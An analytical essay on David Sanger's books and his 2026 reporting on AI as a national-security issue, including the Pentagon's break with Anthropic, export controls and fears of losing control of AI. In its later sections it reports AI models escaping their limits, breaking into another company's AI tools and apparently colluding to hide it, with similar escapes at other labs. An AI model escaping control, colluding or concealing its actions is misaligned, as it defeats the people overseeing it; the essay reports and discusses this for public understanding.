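Obama's advisers could not decide what to call the attack on Sony. Obama said it sounded like vandalism, though Sanger believed the president knew it was more than that. Obama publicly blamed North Korea in December and imposed sanctions in January, which Sanger doubted the North Koreans felt. Sanger argued that the response would have been far stronger if they had destroyed the same computers with a bomb. The episode illustrates his thesis well, but the attack only partly succeeded. Sony cancelled the film's wide release, then released it online and in a few hundred cinemas, where it probably got more attention than it would have otherwise.

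Sanger's evidence is weaker on American operations against North Korea. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, reviewed *The Perfect Weapon* for the Times, and Gulf News reprinted the review. Pillar noted that Sanger strongly suggests the United States sabotaged North Korean missile tests in 2016 but has only a few hints from officials to go on. In the interview with Fitch, Sanger said outright that American attacks had damaged the missile programme.

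HBO first showed John Maggio's documentary based on the book in October 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election. Maggio interviewed military, intelligence and political officials, and much of the film is about the fear that foreign hackers would interfere in the vote.

### Whether secrecy weakens deterrence

Sanger blamed part of America's weakness on its own secrecy. In a passage quoted by Western Kentucky University, he wrote that the government never properly warned American banks that Iran was likely to attack them, because it did not want to discuss its own cyberweapons or reveal its sources. He also thought secrecy had prevented a public debate that might have produced a strategy. Officials had disagreed about secrecy for years. In 2012, some told him that Iran would be more afraid to provoke the United States if it knew more about American capabilities. Obama preferred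 silence because Iran would find it harder to retaliate for an attack it could not attribute to anyone.

Events after 2012 count against the idea that more openness would have deterred attacks. By then anyone could read that the United States had wrecked centrifuges with computer code, yet North Korea still attacked Sony and Russia still broke into the Democratic National Committee. On Sanger's own account, these governments bet that Washington would not use its cyber skills over something less than war, rather than underestimating those skills. A clear public policy on retaliation might have changed their minds, but a fuller account of the arsenal would not have. Revealing a cyberweapon, unlike parading a missile, can also make it less useful, because it often relies on a flaw that the target will repair once it knows about it.

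The argument is stronger for agreed limits, because a government can hardly propose a ban on planting code in power grids while it refuses to say whether it does so itself. Sanger observed that American officials considered it prudent to plant such code in foreign networks but were outraged to find it in their own. Pillar thought the real obstacle was that governments did not want to give up methods that might be useful in a war, and that exposing sources would not help the public understand that choice. His explanation seems better, because a president could rule out attacks on power grids without revealing any secrets, although secrecy does make it easier for governments to hide their reluctance.

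Pillar also thought Sanger, like most people who write to raise an alarm, exaggerated how little attention officials were paying. Publishers Weekly called *The Perfect Weapon* "perhaps overly worried". Pillar nonetheless considered the book the most comprehensive and readable source on the subject, and praised Sanger for keeping to real events instead of the lurid scenarios common in the field.

### New Cold Wars (2024)

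Sanger wrote his most recent book with Mary K. Brooks, a researcher at the Wilson Center. They asked why the United States had been so confident that a newly democratic Russia and an increasingly rich China would join a Western-led order on American terms. Wilson Center's *New Cold Wars* describes their conclusion that this expectation was "a fantasy". It had seemed reasonable because both countries had so much to gain. Russia needed to keep selling oil and gas, as Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* points out, and a war in Europe would put that trade at risk, but Vladimir Putin still invaded Ukraine.

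The book's most alarming episode comes from the war, and Sanger adapted it for the Times in March 2024. On 6 October 2022 President Biden told donors at a New York town house that the world faced its first direct nuclear threat since the Cuban missile crisis. Sanger reported that behind the remark were American intercepts of Russian officers talking about nuclear weapons, including a senior commander who discussed the logistics of using one on the battlefield. There was no sign that Russia had moved any weapons, but the CIA warned that if Ukrainian forces broke through and threatened Crimea, the chance of nuclear use might rise to 50 per cent or more. Biden therefore had to worry about Ukraine winning too quickly as well as about it losing. The 50 per cent estimate applied only to that scenario, which never happened, and readers cannot verify the intercepts.

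The contest with China was over technology, and the narrative builds toward the Biden administration's efforts to contain Chinese progress, according to the Wilson Center's *China's Rise and Russia's Invasion*. In October 2022 the administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips, which developers need to train AI models, and of the machines that make them. Taiwan manufactures most of these chips, so a Chinese attack on the island would threaten a supply that both American and Chinese companies depend on. Sanger also reported on the use of AI in the war in Ukraine. American officers used Project Maven, a Pentagon system that picks out likely targets in satellite and drone images, to help the Ukrainians find Russian forces. This gave the Ukrainians a large advantage early on, which shrank as the war shifted to trench fighting and electronic jamming.

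Several reviewers disliked the title. E-International Relations' *Review* says the Cold War metaphor oversimplifies, and the Times reviewer, in Business Standard's *Restoring a broken global order* (2024), thought that what Sanger described looked more like earlier great-power rivalries. The objection has force because the United States traded very little with the Soviet Union but exchanged more than half a trillion dollars' worth of goods with China in 2023.

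Sanger partly answers the objection by using the plural, since he describes at least two conflicts and does not claim that Moscow and Beijing form a single bloc. The term also suits a struggle between nuclear powers that may last decades and that all of them want to keep short of direct war. It fits the economics badly, because Washington had few Soviet industries it could put pressure on during the first Cold War, while the chip controls worked only because China bought American technology. Trade had failed to make China a partner, but it had given each side something to withhold from the other.

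The Australian Institute's reviewer found much of the material familiar but called the book a "must-read" for its interviews and detail. Kirkus Reviews (2024) read it as a call for engagement and peaceful competition.

### What changed between 2009 and 2024

The dangers in the first two books came largely from weak or isolated states and the militants inside them. Pakistan worried Sanger most. In *Confront and Conceal* he reported that for a few days in 2009 American officials feared the Taliban had a nuclear bomb. The Express Tribune's *US thought Taliban had nuclear bomb in 2009* (2012) recounts that Obama sent to the region a team trained to find and disable such a bomb. Pakistan checked its arsenal and found nothing missing, and some officials later suspected that eavesdroppers had misunderstood the dialect. By 2024 Sanger's focus had shifted from Pakistan to Russia and China, and from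 drones and computer worms to export controls and, once again, nuclear threats.

Sanger's view of China changed most. In 2009 he wanted Obama to work with Beijing on energy and climate change. Cohen thought Sanger accepted the argument that engagement had been oversold but seemed indifferent to China's military build-up and human rights record. In *New Cold Wars* Sanger criticised Washington for confidence he had partly shared. He had also grown less sure of American leverage. *The Inheritance* implied that a president who paid attention and negotiated could repair much of the damage. By *The Perfect Weapon* he argued that poor countries with few computers had the advantage in cyber conflict because they had less to lose.

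He continued to rely on senior officials, and reviewers have seen that as both his main strength and his main weakness. Joshua Huminski, reviewing *The Perfect Weapon* in *Diplomatic Courier*, valued the access because it showed what the participants were thinking. Ricks, whose criticism was the most specific, wrote that *Confront and Conceal* tends to depict the world as Obama and Donilon saw it, with Donilon as the hero and the generals among the villains. Gawthorpe wondered which sides of the story Sanger's connections had left out. Rothkopf, who admired the book, noted that a cynic might suspect the White House of breaking its own secrecy rules to improve the president's image, and that this was one of the few subjects on which Sanger shed no direct light.

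Sanger told Columbia Journalism Review that there was "a huge amount of groupthink in Washington" and that the only remedy he had found was travel. In Washington he had accepted the view that Obama quickly abandoned Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak during the 2011 uprising. Then he spent an evening in Egypt with young people who had been in Tahrir Square, who told him that Obama had dithered. Travel is less help when he writes about a meeting in the Situation Room, where the only witnesses are the officials whose decisions he is judging.

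## Reporting on artificial intelligence as a national security matter

Sanger came to artificial intelligence (AI) through his reporting on computer chips, cyber conflict and nuclear weapons. He first wrote about how armed forces might use it. By 2026 he was also covering a dispute between the Pentagon and an American AI company, and warnings from inside the industry that its systems could escape human control.

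### Military AI and the Biden rules

In May 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Sanger (2023) wrote an analysis of what such systems might mean for war. He began with the limits on chip sales to China that President Biden had announced in October 2022 and presented partly as help for American industry. According to Sanger, officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council also intended the limits as arms control. Without the chips, China's military might take longer to build AI weapons, which would give governments time to work out some rules.

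He explained the danger of speed most fully. Patriot missile batteries have long had an automatic mode, in which they fire without a human order when targets arrive faster than people can react, though human supervisors are supposed to be able to stop them. AI could force the same pace on many other military decisions, and commanders might then strike by accident or respond to a false warning. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chair who had advised the Pentagon, told Sanger that nobody had solved this problem. Sanger also noticed that chatbots refused to explain how to cripple nuclear centrifuges, which the United States had already done without using chatbots.

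More than a thousand technologists had recently called for a six-month pause in developing stronger AI systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, rejected the idea: "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop." Trump's officials made the same argument three years later.

Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. The New York Times' *Biden Administration Outlines Government 'Guardrails' for A.I. Tools* (2024) describes limits on using AI in decisions "varying from nuclear weapons to granting asylum". The following month, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, renewed a commitment to keep a human "in the loop", according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

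*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that Trump told officials in January 2025 to end Biden's measures regulating advanced models. On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and from several suppliers. It also requires testing, forbids unlawful surveillance and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, and a classified annex was to follow, so outsiders cannot tell what replaced Biden's nuclear guardrail.

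Commentators disagreed about whether policy was becoming more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move from putting caution first to putting speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC complained of "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare thought the administration was becoming more careful. They were using different starting points, since the memorandum is looser than Biden's policy but stricter than the policy of Trump's own first year in office.

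### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

On 16 August 2026, Sanger and three Times colleagues, Dustin Volz, Ana Swanson and Julian Barnes, published a long article on the administration's handling of AI. It is available in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Much of it concerns Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

The military had been using a version of Claude on classified networks. Pentagon officials told the reporters that Anthropic had presented them with 25 pages of restrictions on its use. By February, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, two restrictions were left. Amodei wanted assurances that the military would not use the company's products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Hegseth answered that Raytheon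 does not dictate how the military uses the missiles it makes. When Amodei would not give way, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned it from military use.

Hegseth had a serious point, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no such power over a company. The missile comparison is weaker, since a missile has one purpose and a buyer can use a general AI model in ways its maker never intended. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, gave a more practical reason for the break when he said the Pentagon had relied too heavily on one supplier.

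About two months after the February meeting, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The reporters thought it could be "the most powerful new cyberweapon in history", but the Pentagon had just barred itself from using it. The NSA, which had helped write Stuxnet, continued to use Mythos. Officials said the agency had permission to do so on an "experimental" basis, to test the military's defences and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

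In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest contractors that they would risk all their Pentagon business unless their software for weapons and control systems was free of Anthropic products by 1 September. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official said the second letter was temporary and the order to purge Anthropic from the department was absolute. By then, officials said, the military had replaced Claude in nearly all the systems that had used it, and had stopped using Anthropic's tools in the Maven targeting system during the war with Iran.

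### The evidence for "whim and influence"

The reporters concluded that the administration's decisions on AI had been "driven more by whim and influence than an articulated set of principles". The subheading on the Inquirer's copy calls the approach "shambolic", but the reporters did not use that word in the text.

Their evidence that policy kept changing is strong. The Times saw a copy of the second Air Force letter, and many of the other reversals were public. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia, the leading American chip maker, from selling one of its last permitted AI chips in China. In July it allowed the sales again in return for a share of the revenue, after Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In June 2026 it cut off access to Mythos for foreign citizens, including some engineers who had built it, and two weeks later restored their access without a public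 explanation.

The account of the NSA depends on unnamed sources. A "recently departed senior U.S. official" said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". An official who had recently left the administration said that "panic set in" at the Pentagon. These could be the same person, and someone who had opposed the ban would have reason to describe it this way. The story of the 25 pages comes from Anthropic's opponents at the Pentagon, and the article contains no comment from the company. Klare describes one demand more narrowly, writing that Anthropic objected to *mass* surveillance of Americans.

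Three outside experts, all of whom had served under Democratic presidents, spoke under their own names. The most critical, Chris McGuire, called Trump's export control policy "incoherent". The reporters noted that he had worked for Biden and was a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Readers can also check his complaint against the public record of the chip sales.

"Influence" is easier to support than "whim". The reporters wrote that David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump, helped persuade him in May to scrap a draft order for compulsory safety reviews, and the Nvidia decision followed a meeting with Huang. But the administration had stated some principles. NSPM-11, which the August article does not mention, sets out four under the headings adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against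 its policies, but lets them make exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing. The NSA's "experimental" use of Mythos might fit such an exception, though the reporters did not say what authority the agency had. That would make the NSA's position less chaotic than it looked, but would not explain why the government shut foreigners out of Mythos and then let them back in.

### The review of new models

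Early in August, officials told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that the government would review their new models to ensure that nobody could use them to make biological weapons, break into classified systems or attack the networks that control nuclear weapons. The executive order behind the reviews, signed on 2 June, created a voluntary scheme, although the August article makes it sound compulsory. Klare explains that the NSA decides which systems are powerful enough to be covered, and developers may then submit them before release. The draft that Trump dropped in May would have required a 90-day review. Sacks and others had argued that this would give Chinese competitors an advantage.

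The scheme exempts open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make many of these models. Users can alter an open model, including its safeguards, and its maker cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. An executive briefed on the policy, who would not be named for fear of angering the administration, told the reporters that the exemption made no sense because open models could be just as dangerous.

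The reporters cited no official reason for the exemption. One possible reason is that Washington cannot make a Chinese company submit its work, and a rule that bound only American developers might push customers toward Chinese models. That is an argument for exempting foreign models, but it does not justify exempting open models made in the United States. Any dangers in an open model need to be found before its release.

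### Warnings of catastrophe and the race with China

In September Sanger and Volz wrote about a different danger, that people might lose control of AI altogether. The Italian magazine Internazionale published a translation, *Trump sottovaluta i rischi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Sanger and Volz, 2026). They contrasted warnings that AI could end civilisation, a risk some people put at 10 per cent, with what they called the total paralysis of the American government.

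They began with an incident at OpenAI in which some of its models got past the limits set for them, broke into another company's store of AI tools and seemed to work together to hide what they had done. More than 1,300 people working in AI then signed a letter to the government. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and accused both it and OpenAI of racing to build superhuman systems while expressing concern in public. Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

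When a reporter asked Trump on 10 September whether he feared that AI would wipe out humanity, he said he did not and that he was much more concerned about losing the race. He again rejected calls for more oversight after Amodei's essay, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in rapidly* (2026).

The administration's main argument against a pause was that China would not stop if America did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this case more fully than Trump. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". The experts Sanger and his colleagues consulted in August thought America's lead in advanced models was perhaps six months or less, so a pause of that length by the United States alone could erase it. Sanger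 and Volz acknowledged that many computer scientists thought the alarms were exaggerated. The White House did not let its AI officials speak to the reporters for the article, and said only that it was balancing innovation with safety.

Bessent's argument is strong against a pause by one country but much weaker against a joint one. Sanger and his colleagues had reported in August that some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of arms control for AI, though nobody knew how they would work. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told them that China seemed more interested in talks on AI than on nuclear weapons or missile defence. Xi was due in Washington later in September. Sanger and Volz noted that when Trump talked about the visit, he dwelt on the state dinner and not on a possible agreement.

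The writers' judgement of "total paralysis" goes too far. A month earlier, Sanger and Volz had described the June ban on foreigners as the most heavy-handed control the AI industry had ever faced. The administration had acted, though erratically, to keep dangerous tools away from foreigners, but it had no policy for a system that escaped its makers.

Both articles also simplify the workers' letter, describing it as a call to slow development. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development later, and did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". A government worried about China could grant this much more modest request without giving up its lead.

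Sanger and Volz compared the letter to the one Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. In both cases, scientists were warning a president about a powerful new technology. But as Posner (2026) points out in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Einstein and Leo Szilard were urging Roosevelt to build the bomb before Germany did. Einstein and Szilard's argument was closer to Bessent's than to the AI workers'.

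After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that Pakistani scientists might help al-Qaeda build a nuclear bomb. They adopted what became known as the "1 per cent doctrine", which held that the government should act on even a very small risk if the consequences would be enormous. The same reasoning supports taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously at odds far below 10 per cent. But it does not settle the dispute with Trump, whose officials believe that losing to China would also be a catastrophe. Similar reasoning also helped take the United States into the Iraq war, whose costs Sanger described in *The Inheritance*.

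### Sanger's own view of the risk

Sanger does not appear to have stated a personal view, in an interview, talk or television appearance in 2025 or 2026, on the chance that AI will cause human extinction or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He comments often on CNN, so he may have mentioned either in passing. He shares the bylines of the 2026 articles with other reporters, so a reader cannot safely treat any opinion in them as his alone.

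The August article compares AI with nuclear weapons. CIA director John Ratcliffe had said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Sanger and his colleagues agreed that the moment resembled the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb and was trying to delay the Soviet one, but they gave two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Private companies build AI and sell it to everyone, whereas only governments held nuclear weapons. Developers also update many of the strongest models every week and discover what the models can do along the way, while the basic technology of the bomb has changed little in 80 years.

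They could have added a third difference, that a warhead does not act on its own. Arms control has mostly been about who has weapons, how many, and whether they might use them. Sanger and Volz came closer to this point in September, when they reported that computer scientists were urging Americans to think of AI less as a tool and more as another species they would have to live with.

### Room for the risk of losing control

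Sanger's background prepares him to cover the parts of the subject that involve states well. He can explain why a model that finds software flaws is valuable to the NSA, and he connects it to earlier Chinese intrusions into American communications networks, water systems and power grids. He also understands why a limit on chip exports can be a form of arms control. These topics extend the argument of *The Perfect Weapon*, and the danger in each comes from a rival government or a decision made too fast.

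Sanger at first gave much less space to loss of control over AI. In 2023 he mentioned "computers that lock out their human creators" among "the nightmares conjured by Hollywood", then focused on military uses. In August 2026 the reporters gave escaping AI agents part of one paragraph, saying that Trump had shown no concern about them. They also described a government review aimed at people misusing models, but didn't ask whether it would test for models that evade their makers' control.

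The September article is the exception. It begins with the escape at OpenAI and explains misalignment and recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems will become able to improve themselves without human help. But Sanger and Volz focused mainly on why Washington had not responded. They did not explain how the models got out or how their makers could prevent it, and readers need to know both to judge whether the White House was right to be calm.

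National security reporters can cover those questions alongside science reporters. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington defence research institute, treats alignment as a security problem in its own right. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half the respondents had worked for the Defense Department, where Sanger has spent decades finding sources.

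The Times also has a legal interest in the industry, because it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for alleged copyright infringement of its news articles, which the companies deny. Both 2026 articles disclose the lawsuit. The September article puts an OpenAI failure first, but the incident was real and other companies had similar ones. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in a letter to the heads of AI companies that Anthropic and Meta had also reported escapes after internal reviews. Sanger and Volz referred to these only as incidents at "other laboratories", so readers would have learned which company's models escaped first, but not that Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, had the same problem.
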